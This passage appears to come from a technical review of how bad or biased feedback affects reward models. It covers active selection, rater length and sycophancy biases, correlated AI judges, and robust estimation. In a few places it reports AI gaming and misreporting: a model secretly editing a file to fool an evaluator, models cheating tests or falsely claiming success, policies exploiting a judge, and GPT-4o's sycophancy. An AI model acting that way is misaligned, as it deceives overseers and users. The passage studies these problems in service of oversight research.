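Fine-tuning worked much better than rubrics, which did not help Haiku 4.5, but it needs thousands of expert samples up front. Fine-tuning on a small number of samples made the story judge agree less with the expert. A developer who can get only a few hundred reviews could therefore make a judge worse by training on them.

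The reasons in the expert's written comments were more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a judge to predict only the scores, the model learned to exploit the judge within 200 steps of every update. A judge that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both.

They also retrained the story model from its starting point with judges from different stages of the process. The first judge, trained only on answers from the untrained model, could not produce the full improvement, but the second and third, which were also trained on later answers, could do so. This supports the earlier proposal to reset a model after correcting its reward model, and the claim that fresh feedback can repair a weak judge.

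These results come from one or two runs per method. The expert was a language model, which can grade thousands of answers by the same standards. Human experts may tire and disagree with each other, so the savings could be smaller with people.

### Choosing items or drawing them at random

Xu, Lu and colleagues found that sending uncertain comparisons to the judge worked better than sending random ones. Ye and Benton also tried choosing which answers to learn from, but it made no difference. From a pool of about 100 answers, they picked 5 to 10 to include in the cheap judge's instructions. They picked answers at random, answers on which ten grades from the cheap judge varied most, or answers on which the cheap judge and the expert disagreed most. The average difference in quality between these methods was smaller than the difference between two sets of instructions written from the same answers.

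The experiments used the selected items for different purposes. The router replaces the reward model's verdict on one comparison and changes nothing else, so a call is useful only if the reward model would have been wrong. The developer therefore needs to find likely mistakes. In Ye and Benton's experiment, comments on a few answers had to improve the grading of thousands of others. An answer that is hard for the judge to grade may be an odd case, and comments on it may do little to improve the grading of the rest.

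The measures of doubt also differed. Repeated grades of the same story can vary because its quality is debatable, while the router detects a lack of similar training data. Selecting 10 items from 100 also leaves less room for improvement than selecting from thousands.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting pairs for DPO when the current model writes the answers. Across several models and judges, choosing pairs by uncertainty had no consistent advantage over choosing at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well. Choosing by uncertainty helped most clearly with Gemma-2B, a small model. Its accuracy on general tests hardly changed, whereas with random selection some runs collapsed and accuracy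 fell by an average of 10 to 12 points.

However, this is weak evidence against the router. Oh and colleagues tested a method that first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, but then picks the pairs with the largest estimated margins. Those are the pairs whose outcome the model predicts most confidently, and under the Bradley-Terry formula they usually carry the least information. In theory, better selection rules can reduce the number of labels needed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on that number that adapts to the problem's difficulty, and a simple rule for choosing uncertain pairs.

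The router's own measure has the same weakness as the Bayesian last layer. Wrong labels make similar comparisons look familiar just as correct labels do, so a shared bias in the training data stays hidden from the reviewer who could correct it.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the expert's time for catching confident mistakes. The model answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. The expert checks the questions whose answers agree least, along with some whose answers agree strongly but that are unlike any question the expert has already confirmed. The model trains on the remaining confident answers unchecked.

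Xu, Parmar and colleagues prove that adding N unchecked labels to M expert labels reduces the model's shortfall by a factor of at least

√(1 + N(1 − 2ε)²/M)

where ε is the error rate of the unchecked labels. With 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 unchecked ones, the factor is 2.1 at a 20% error rate and 1.2 at 40%. The proof assumes that the errors are random, so it does not cover the confident, repeated mistakes that the method tries to catch.

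In one test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% when the expert checked randomly selected items, to 36.6% when the expert checked the most uncertain items, and to 43.6% with CoAct. CoAct also trains on unchecked answers and on new questions that it generates, so selection explains only part of its lead. On competition problems, CoAct scored 8.5% after the first round, compared with 11.4% for random selection.

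Conflict-aware sampling, which Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, proposed, compares the reward model with the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers. The method measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies above or below the average for that prompt, does the same for the logarithm of the answer's probability, and takes the difference:

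conflict = | standardised reward − standardised log-probability |

An answer with a reward 1.5 deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 deviations below average has a conflict of 2. The method also checks whether the reward model and the language model rank the answers similarly. It sends a prompt's answers to a reviewer if the rankings agree too little and the average conflict is high, then retrains the reward model on the reviewer's verdicts.

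Comparing the reward model's score with the language model's probability can expose a mistake the reward model makes with high confidence, because the language model provides a separate assessment. In one example, a user asked how to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals. The reward model's training data contained no examples of environmental harm, and it gave a high score to an answer with instructions. The language model assigned that answer a low probability. If it had assigned a high one, the method would have missed the mistake.

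Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness, using a reward model or GPT-4o in place of human reviewers. With the strictest selection and a reward model as reviewer, the average harm score (lower is safer) was −2.90, compared with −0.64 when the reward model reviewed the same number of random items and 3.92 with no review. The corresponding helpfulness scores (higher is better) were 3.36, 1.03 and −2.32.

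Targeting helped here even though the reviews were used to retrain the reward model, as in Ye and Benton's study. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues deliberately left whole categories of harm out of the reward model's training, leaving large gaps to find. But the random baseline also improved on safety, from 2.27 to −0.64, when the stricter threshold reduced the number of reviewed items. Targeting cannot explain that improvement, so part of targeting's measured advantage may come from differences between training runs.

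Random and targeted checks can also complement each other. Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model follows length instead of accuracy, and the longer answer is also more accurate in 90% of pairs. Only the other 10% can show which one the model follows, so most random checks would be uninformative, while a developer who looks for those pairs can settle the question with the first one. Random checks are still necessary to find problems the developer did not suspect and to measure how common errors are.

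### Learning by asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to use both kinds of check. An agent faces T situations in turn, where some mistakes are irreversible, and in each one it can act or ask a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that situation, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

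In general, an agent cannot safely learn to act without help. If the share of situations in which it asks falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even with a perfect mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

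Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help can fall to zero under two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must come from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations.

Their algorithm asks the mentor at random with a fixed probability, which teaches it the mentor's rule and limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The agent therefore acts alone only where the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case, which limits the harm from each mistake. The distance test resembles the router's uncertainty measure, and the random questions cover familiar situations in which the agent may be confidently wrong.

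The number of questions can still be very large. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent faces T situations, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent facing a million situations asks about 10% of the time when n is 1 and about 72% of the time when n is 10. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so a practical system would need much more structure than the proof assumes.

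*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. It proves that total regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent's average performance approaches the standard it is learning from while it asks less often over time.

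In the 2024 theory, regret is measured against the mentor, who follows the same rule no matter how many questions arrive. If a pipeline's trusted reviewer also prefers long answers, a model could have zero regret and still learn to write long answers.

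## Whether bad feedback is random or systematic

The harm done by wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors weaken the training signal, while systematic errors consistently favor the wrong goal, which a reward model can then learn with high confidence.

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by one point on the log-odds scale, so careful raters choose it 73% of the time. If they accidentally reverse a random 20% of their labels, the short answer still wins 64% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to those labels estimates a margin of 0.57, which is too small but has the right sign. Suppose instead that the raters make no accidental errors, but each gives the long answer a bonus of 1.5 points for looking thorough. The short answer then wins only 38% of the time, and the estimated margin is −0.5. Collecting more labels makes both estimates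 more precise, so in the second case the developer becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

A reward model can fit the biased labels perfectly, which leaves a robust method little to correct. Ordinary training also goes wrong, as it does when a checker's J is below zero.

### Two kinds of flipped label in simulation

Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in simulations where they knew the true preferences. Each comparison had 10 or 50 numerical features, and the true margin was a weighted sum of them. The weights form a vector whose direction determines how any two answers rank and whose size determines how strong the preferences are. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in sets of 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, estimated the weights from each set, and ran each setting 100 times.

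In one design the flips were random. In the other, they became more likely as an irrelevant feature grew, and the features had skewed distributions. The direction error in the table is the angle between the true and estimated weights, in radians. The overall error is the distance between them divided by the size of the true weights, so it also includes errors in the size of the estimated weights.

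| Method | Random flips: direction | Random flips: overall | Feature-dependent flips: direction | Feature-dependent flips: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.566 | 0.526 |

Under random flips, RW-DPO removed 40% of DPO's overall error but hardly changed the estimate's direction. The features in this design were symmetric, so the errors on either side balanced, and on average DPO's estimate pointed the right way and was only too small, which a robust method can correct. The remaining direction error is mostly sampling noise, which more labels would reduce.

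When label flips depended on the irrelevant feature, they shifted DPO's estimate away from the true direction, and more labels would not correct the error. RW-DPO had the smallest direction error of the robust methods, but it corrected little of the shift because it starts from the DPO fit. With 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the direction error from 0.277 to 0.242. With 40% flipped, DPO and RW-DPO were both off by about 58 degrees, and no method recovered the true direction.

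A real length bias could be worse than the simulated flips because it always favours the longer answer. Each simulated flip reversed the correct label whichever answer that label favoured, so even these flips balanced out when the features were symmetric. If raters give length as much weight as everything that should count, and length is unrelated to quality, the estimate turns by 45 degrees even with symmetric features. Luo and colleagues describe a similar theoretical case, in which the labels follow a second preference wherever it conflicts with the true one. DPO moves towards the second preference, and RW-DPO stays near it.

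### Biases in human and AI raters

Length bias is easy to measure, and its size varies widely. In the human comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. AI judges can favour longer answers much more strongly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a benchmark that compares AI judges with human annotators in several languages. When a judge picked a winner in a pair that the humans had rated as a tie, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Without a length bias, the figure should be close to 50%.

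The judges also differed in their preference for length. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. Taken together, the judges favoured whichever answer came first. A developer can cancel that bias by showing each pair in both orders, but can't cancel a preference for length as simply.

A preference for longer answers does the most harm when it conflicts with something important. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer. Preference scores were also negatively associated with ratings of the qualities most important for safety, in both short and long cases. This is a correlation, but a model trained on those preferences could easily become less safe.

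Expert comparisons of legal work are more reassuring. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys made 1,530 comparisons on 30 tasks, between documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. A single comparison favoured the better document only 66.9% of the time, but rankings that combined the comparisons for each task had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. The attorneys' errors mostly cancelled out, as random errors should. The result is weaker evidence if the better documents were also longer, because a preference for length would then have produced the same order.

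Raters may also reward agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

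The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but training pushes the model towards agreement on the others. Suppose a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and the penalty strength β is 0.2. In the ideal solution, a half-point bonus for agreement raises that rate to 84%, while a half-point bonus for correction lowers it to 3%. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

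The evidence on confident tone is older. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that raters are more likely to accept a statement as true if it sounds assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a narrower bias in preference datasets. Raters marked down expressions of doubt, but they did not favour expressions of certainty, and chose plain text 9% more often. A model trained on their choices could learn to leave out "I'm not sure" even when the doubt is justified.

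Training on human labels can also weaken an unwanted preference. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark 19 features of each text and estimated how much each feature added to the model's score. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09.

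The trained reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, and it is hard to tell whether the model or the label was wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. The raters may have mislabelled many of the pairs in this second group, or the two AI systems may share a bias, as members of an ensemble often do.

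### Hidden behaviour and correlated errors

Even a careful evaluator can make systematic errors when they cannot see part of the model's behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. In a later experiment, a language model convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist by secretly editing a file. Other models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs properly.

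Even if evaluators initially overrate and underrate behaviour equally often, training selects for the behaviour they overrate, so most errors in later feedback are overratings.

Shared working conditions could also bias feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress changes which answers raters prefer. It offers a plan for testing this but no data yet. The paper distinguishes a persistent shift in raters' average preference from correlation between raters. If most raters spend months under the same strain, averaging more labels won't remove the shift, even if each rater errs independently. Correlation between raters makes averaging less effective at reducing the remaining errors. If the errors in 1,000 labels have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the average of those labels is only as precise as the average of about 91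 independent labels.

Correlated errors are a particular concern when AI systems do research that people find hard to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents produce the evidence that the next model is safe. Someone has to judge, for example, whether a laboratory test of honesty predicts how a model will behave once people rely on it. People can be wrong about such questions in consistent ways, and training for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

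Suppose ten research papers support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers may share them too.

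Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on argument, but they cite some measurements from recent models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many current errors easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder work, where the first clear sign of a mistake might be that a dangerous model is already in use.

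### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

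Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

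The updated model did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers warned that its behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

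The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal, because such trials also relied on thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers. Users who liked being agreed with could therefore influence both the training and the test. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback may be especially biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but it describes ChatGPT's thumbs ratings well.

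OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

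Fresh observations led to a correction within four days, which defenders of ordinary training can cite in its favor. But the correction came only after the model was released in a product with 500 million weekly users. A model that gave subtly worse medical advice might have stayed in use much longer.

OpenAI took longer to trace ChatGPT's bias towards mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that these mentions rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and training spread the bias to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out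 of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same bias.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

If a developer knows why evaluators make a systematic error, the feedback may still be useful. When the robot hand was only in front of the ball, an evaluator who approved mistakenly believed it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training reinforces what the hand actually did. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to the grasp the evaluator believed had happened, so that the robot learns to grasp the ball.

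In their theory, R(ω) is how much the evaluator values a feature ω, such as "the ball is grasped". The true value of a run and the feedback on it are

true value = Σ λ(ω)R(ω)

feedback = Σ b(ω)R(ω)

λ(ω) is the degree to which the feature is actually present, and b(ω) is the degree to which the evaluator believes it is. A developer who knows the beliefs can solve the second equation for the values R, then substitute them into the first to score what really happened.

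The solution is not always unique. Suppose an evaluator gives 6 points to every run in which the ball appears grasped and lifted. Grasping might be worth 6 points and lifting nothing, or each might be worth 3, so this feedback doesn't determine the score for a run that only grasps the ball. If the evaluator also gives 2 points to a run that appears to grasp the ball without lifting it, then grasping is worth 2 points and lifting 4.

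Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of every run if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Specifically, every combination of features that can occur must be a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed occurred. The beliefs can be wrong about every run, as long as the developer knows what they were.

This condition is hard to meet because nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. But Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the evaluator can be enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows and still leaves only one solution. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

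The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes a simpler version that adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each rater can judge the answers. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

A model of raters' beliefs is not enough to determine whether a bias is a mistake. One rater may choose long answers because she wrongly believes they are more accurate, while another just likes long answers. Their labels can be identical, but only the first rater would want the developer to correct hers. The developer has to find out what the raters believed, perhaps by asking them, or decide which of their preferences should count.

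Where the developer has already decided that a preference is unwanted, a penalty can offset it without any model of beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For a prompt containing a false belief, it is

max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree with the user, and m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user. If agreeing answers all score 2 and correcting answers all score 1, the penalty is exactly one point. The trained model then agrees as often as it did before training, so any sycophancy it started with remains. The method also needs a program that detects agreement, and a model in training may learn to endorse a false belief in ways that the program misses.

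### A test for a given dataset

A developer can test whether errors in a dataset are random with respect to length by having a trusted reviewer judge a random sample of comparisons without seeing the original labels. The developer then compares the raters' error rates on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is. Random errors should be equally common in both groups, provided the pairs are about equally difficult.

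| Dataset | Errors when the longer answer is better | Errors when the shorter answer is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Length bias | 8% | 32% | 20% |

These two datasets have the same overall error rate, so counting wrong labels would not distinguish them. With 200 comparisons in each group, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

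The same figures give the size of the bias. In the second dataset, raters choose the longer answer 92% of the time when it is better and 32% when it is worse, which are 2.44 and −0.75 in log-odds. The average of the two, 0.84, is the effect of length, and half the difference, 1.60, is the effect of quality. Since quality has the larger effect, a reward model fitted to these labels would usually still score a better short answer above a worse long one, though by a smaller margin than it should.

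Shapira and colleagues define a similar measure for sycophancy, which is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one when the prompt contains a false belief. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices, a reward model fitted to enough of them favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.28 and the reward model favours correction.

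A developer can reuse the reviewed sample to test for other biases, such as a preference for agreement or a confident tone, but has to think of each one first. The test also misses any bias that the reviewer shares with the raters.

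## Whether a pipeline can measure how bad its feedback is

Several robust methods need the corruption rate ε as an input, but adaptive methods are designed to work without it. Adaptive methods can often estimate the true preferences well despite wrong labels. Finding the individual wrong labels is much harder, and a developer usually cannot work out from the feedback alone how far off the estimate may be.

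### Finding the wrong labels

Suppose a developer knows that answer A is better than answer B by a margin of d, and only has to decide whether someone flipped the one label on this pair. A flip is as likely as not. An honest label favours A with probability σ(d), and a flipped label favours B with the same probability, so the best rule is to call the label flipped whenever it favours B. The rule fails when an honest rater happened to prefer B, and when a flip turned such a vote into a vote for A. In both cases the probability of a mistake is

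σ(−|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 27% at a margin of 1 and 3% at a margin of 3.5. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule can do better with one label, even though the developer in this example knows the true margin, which a real reward model has to estimate.

Flips are usually rarer than this, which makes each one harder to pick out. If 10% of labels are flipped and the margin is 1, a label that favours the weaker answer has only a 23% chance of being a flip. It is more likely to be an honest minority vote, so the rule with the fewest mistakes flags nothing and misses every flip. Flagging such labels reduces the number of mistakes only at margins above 2.2.

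Finding every flip in a large dataset takes even wider margins. With 10,000 comparisons, all at a margin of 3.5 and each as likely to be flipped as not, the best rule still makes about 293 mistakes. To expect fewer than one mistake, the developer needs margins above 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Luo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of comparisons has margins below some limit, the chance of finding exactly the right set of flips falls to zero as the dataset grows.

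Counting the labels that a robust method down-weights is therefore a poor way to estimate ε. At the detection rates Luo and colleagues reported for their language model, RW-DPO would down-weight roughly 14% of comparisons when 10% are flipped and 18% when 30% are flipped.

### What repeated labels add

Several labels on the same pair make a flip easier to detect. Suppose a pair has a margin of 1, and a software fault may have swapped its two answers for every rater. The chance of a wrong diagnosis is 27% with one label, 12% with a majority vote of five raters, and 2.7% with a majority vote of fifteen, which is about the same as with one label at a margin of 3.5.

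Repeated labels can also measure the raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose raters err independently, and each rater's error rate is the same whichever answer is better. Let c be a rater's accuracy minus their error rate, so a rater who is right 90% of the time has c = 0.8. For two raters, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is c₁c₂. If they agree on 74% of answer pairs, c₁c₂ is 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%.

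A third rater resolves this. Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

c₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

The first rater is right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that one rater is generally not enough, and neither are two without further information. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites earlier work that puts the minimum at three informative labels per item. The developer must also assume that the raters do better than chance, because three raters who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other just as often as these three do.

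The calculation overstates accuracy when raters share a bias. Suppose all three raters judge by length, and the longer answer is worse in 30% of pairs. If they agree with each other at the same rates as before, the formula still gives 90%, 80% and 70%, but these figures measure how consistently each rater picks the longer answer. The first rater picks the better answer only 66% of the time. With enough such raters, the majority would almost always pick the longer answer and be wrong on 30% of pairs.

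AI judges share many of their mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average error rate is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges a developer adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones and sets a ceiling of 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

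More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, while three stronger models from different companies were worth only 1.4. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so more independence does not guarantee better verdicts.

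### Estimating well without knowing ε

A pipeline can estimate well without finding the wrong labels. Taking the median of a set of ratings, for example, does not require knowing the corruption level ε. For methods that do require ε, Lepski's method can choose a value. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a simple version.

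The developer runs the robust method several times, each time assuming a different upper bound on ε. The estimate's error is provably limited if the true ε is within the assumed bound, but otherwise the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. In the following example, the true value is 1.0 and the true ε is 4%, but the developer knows neither.

| Assumed ceiling on ε | Estimate | Largest error if the ceiling is right | Range |
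|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The method picks the lowest ceiling whose range overlaps the ranges of all higher ceilings. The range for 2.5% does not overlap the one for 5%, so the method picks 5% and reports 0.9.

This works because every range with a correct ceiling contains the true value, so all these ranges overlap. The method therefore never picks a ceiling above 5%, the lowest correct one in the table. It might pick 2.5% by mistake, but only if the range for 2.5% overlaps the range for 5%. Its estimate would then be at most 0.1 + 0.2 from the estimate for 5%, which is at most 0.2 from the true value. Jain and colleagues prove that the error is at most three times the limit for the lowest correct ceiling. A version that looks for a point common to all the ranges reduces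 the factor to two, and no method can do better.

Not knowing ε multiplies the worst-case error by a constant and requires extra runs. Lowering the ceiling on ε from 40% to about 0.3% by repeated halving takes eight runs. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) uses the same technique and also reports an error bound three times as large. It reports some loss of precision on large clean samples as well.

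For reward models, the main obstacle is that nobody has a reliable formula for the largest error of a neural reward model at a given ε (the third column of the table). Jain and colleagues leave even ordinary regression to later work. The method also fails when a second quantity, such as the spread of the clean ratings, is unknown. If 90% of ratings are 0 and 10% are 21, they could be clean ratings with a wide spread and a mean of 2.1, or ratings that should all be 0 with a tenth of them corrupted. Preference labels are similarly ambiguous, because a 73% vote for one answer fits both a margin of 1 with no flips and a margin of 1.3 with 10% random flips. Adapting to an unknown corruption budget C during a training run can also reduce performance on clean feedback.

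### Knowing how far off the estimate may be

Suppose the estimate for the 2.5% ceiling had been 0.75 instead of 0.5. Its range, 0.65 to 0.85, would overlap all the others, so Lepski's method would report 0.75. The true value, 1.0, is outside that range, so reporting "0.75 ± 0.1" would be wrong. The guarantee depends on the limit for the true ε, which the developer still does not know.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out the cost of an honest error margin. They looked for the shortest interval that contains the true mean with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the bad data look like and whatever ε is between 0 and 5%. For n ratings from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its length grows in proportion to

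1/√n + ε when ε is known

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when ε is unknown

With 10,000 clean ratings, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second 0.33. With 1% contamination, they give 0.02 and 0.80. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these are not actual lengths. Extra data helps much less when the developer doesn't know the data are clean. Halving the length for clean data takes 40,000 ratings in total if the developer knows they are clean, and 10¹⁶ if not.

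It is hard to measure how bad feedback is because contaminated data can look clean. If good ratings follow a bell curve centred slightly to the right of zero, and 5% bad ratings are mixed in, mostly on the left, the result looks almost exactly like a clean curve centred on zero. Only the extreme values differ, and they are so rare that detecting the difference takes an enormous dataset. If good ratings follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the match is perfect for shifts of up to 0.05, and no amount of data can separate the two cases. Luo and Gao show that the interval also stops shrinking for bell-shaped data if an attacker can remove good ratings as well as add bad ones.

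A pipeline can produce an accurate estimate without being able to confirm that it is accurate. Suppose two developers have identical ratings from a Laplace distribution. The first developer's data is clean and has a true mean of 0, while the second's is contaminated and has a true mean of 0.05. Any method gives both developers the same estimate. If that estimate is 0, it is exactly right for the first developer and off by 0.05 for the second, and neither can tell which case applies to them.

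Yes-or-no feedback has the same problem in a simpler form. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) considers data with 90% zeros and 10% ones. The true rate of ones could be 10% with no contamination, or zero with 10% contamination, so a valid confidence interval is at least 10 percentage points wide at any sample size. Similarly, if 73% of votes favour answer A and up to 10% of votes could be contaminated, the honest raters' margin could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.46 in log-odds. Near-unanimous votes are more informative. If all 10,000 votes favour A, and the developer knows that fewer than half are contaminated, the chance that an honest rater prefers B is at most about 0.15%.

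*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to estimates of k quantities at once, for which the first term becomes 1/√(log(n/k)). With n = 10,000 ratings and k = 100 quantities, this term is 0.47. The paper also gives evidence that computing a small confidence set takes an impractical amount of data and time, whereas computing good estimates does not.

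*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes milder contamination, in which bad items have the wrong average value but the same measurement noise as good ones. For clean data, the confidence interval's length then shrinks as n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at n = 10,000. If the noise level is also unknown, the length shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8), which is 0.32 at the same n.

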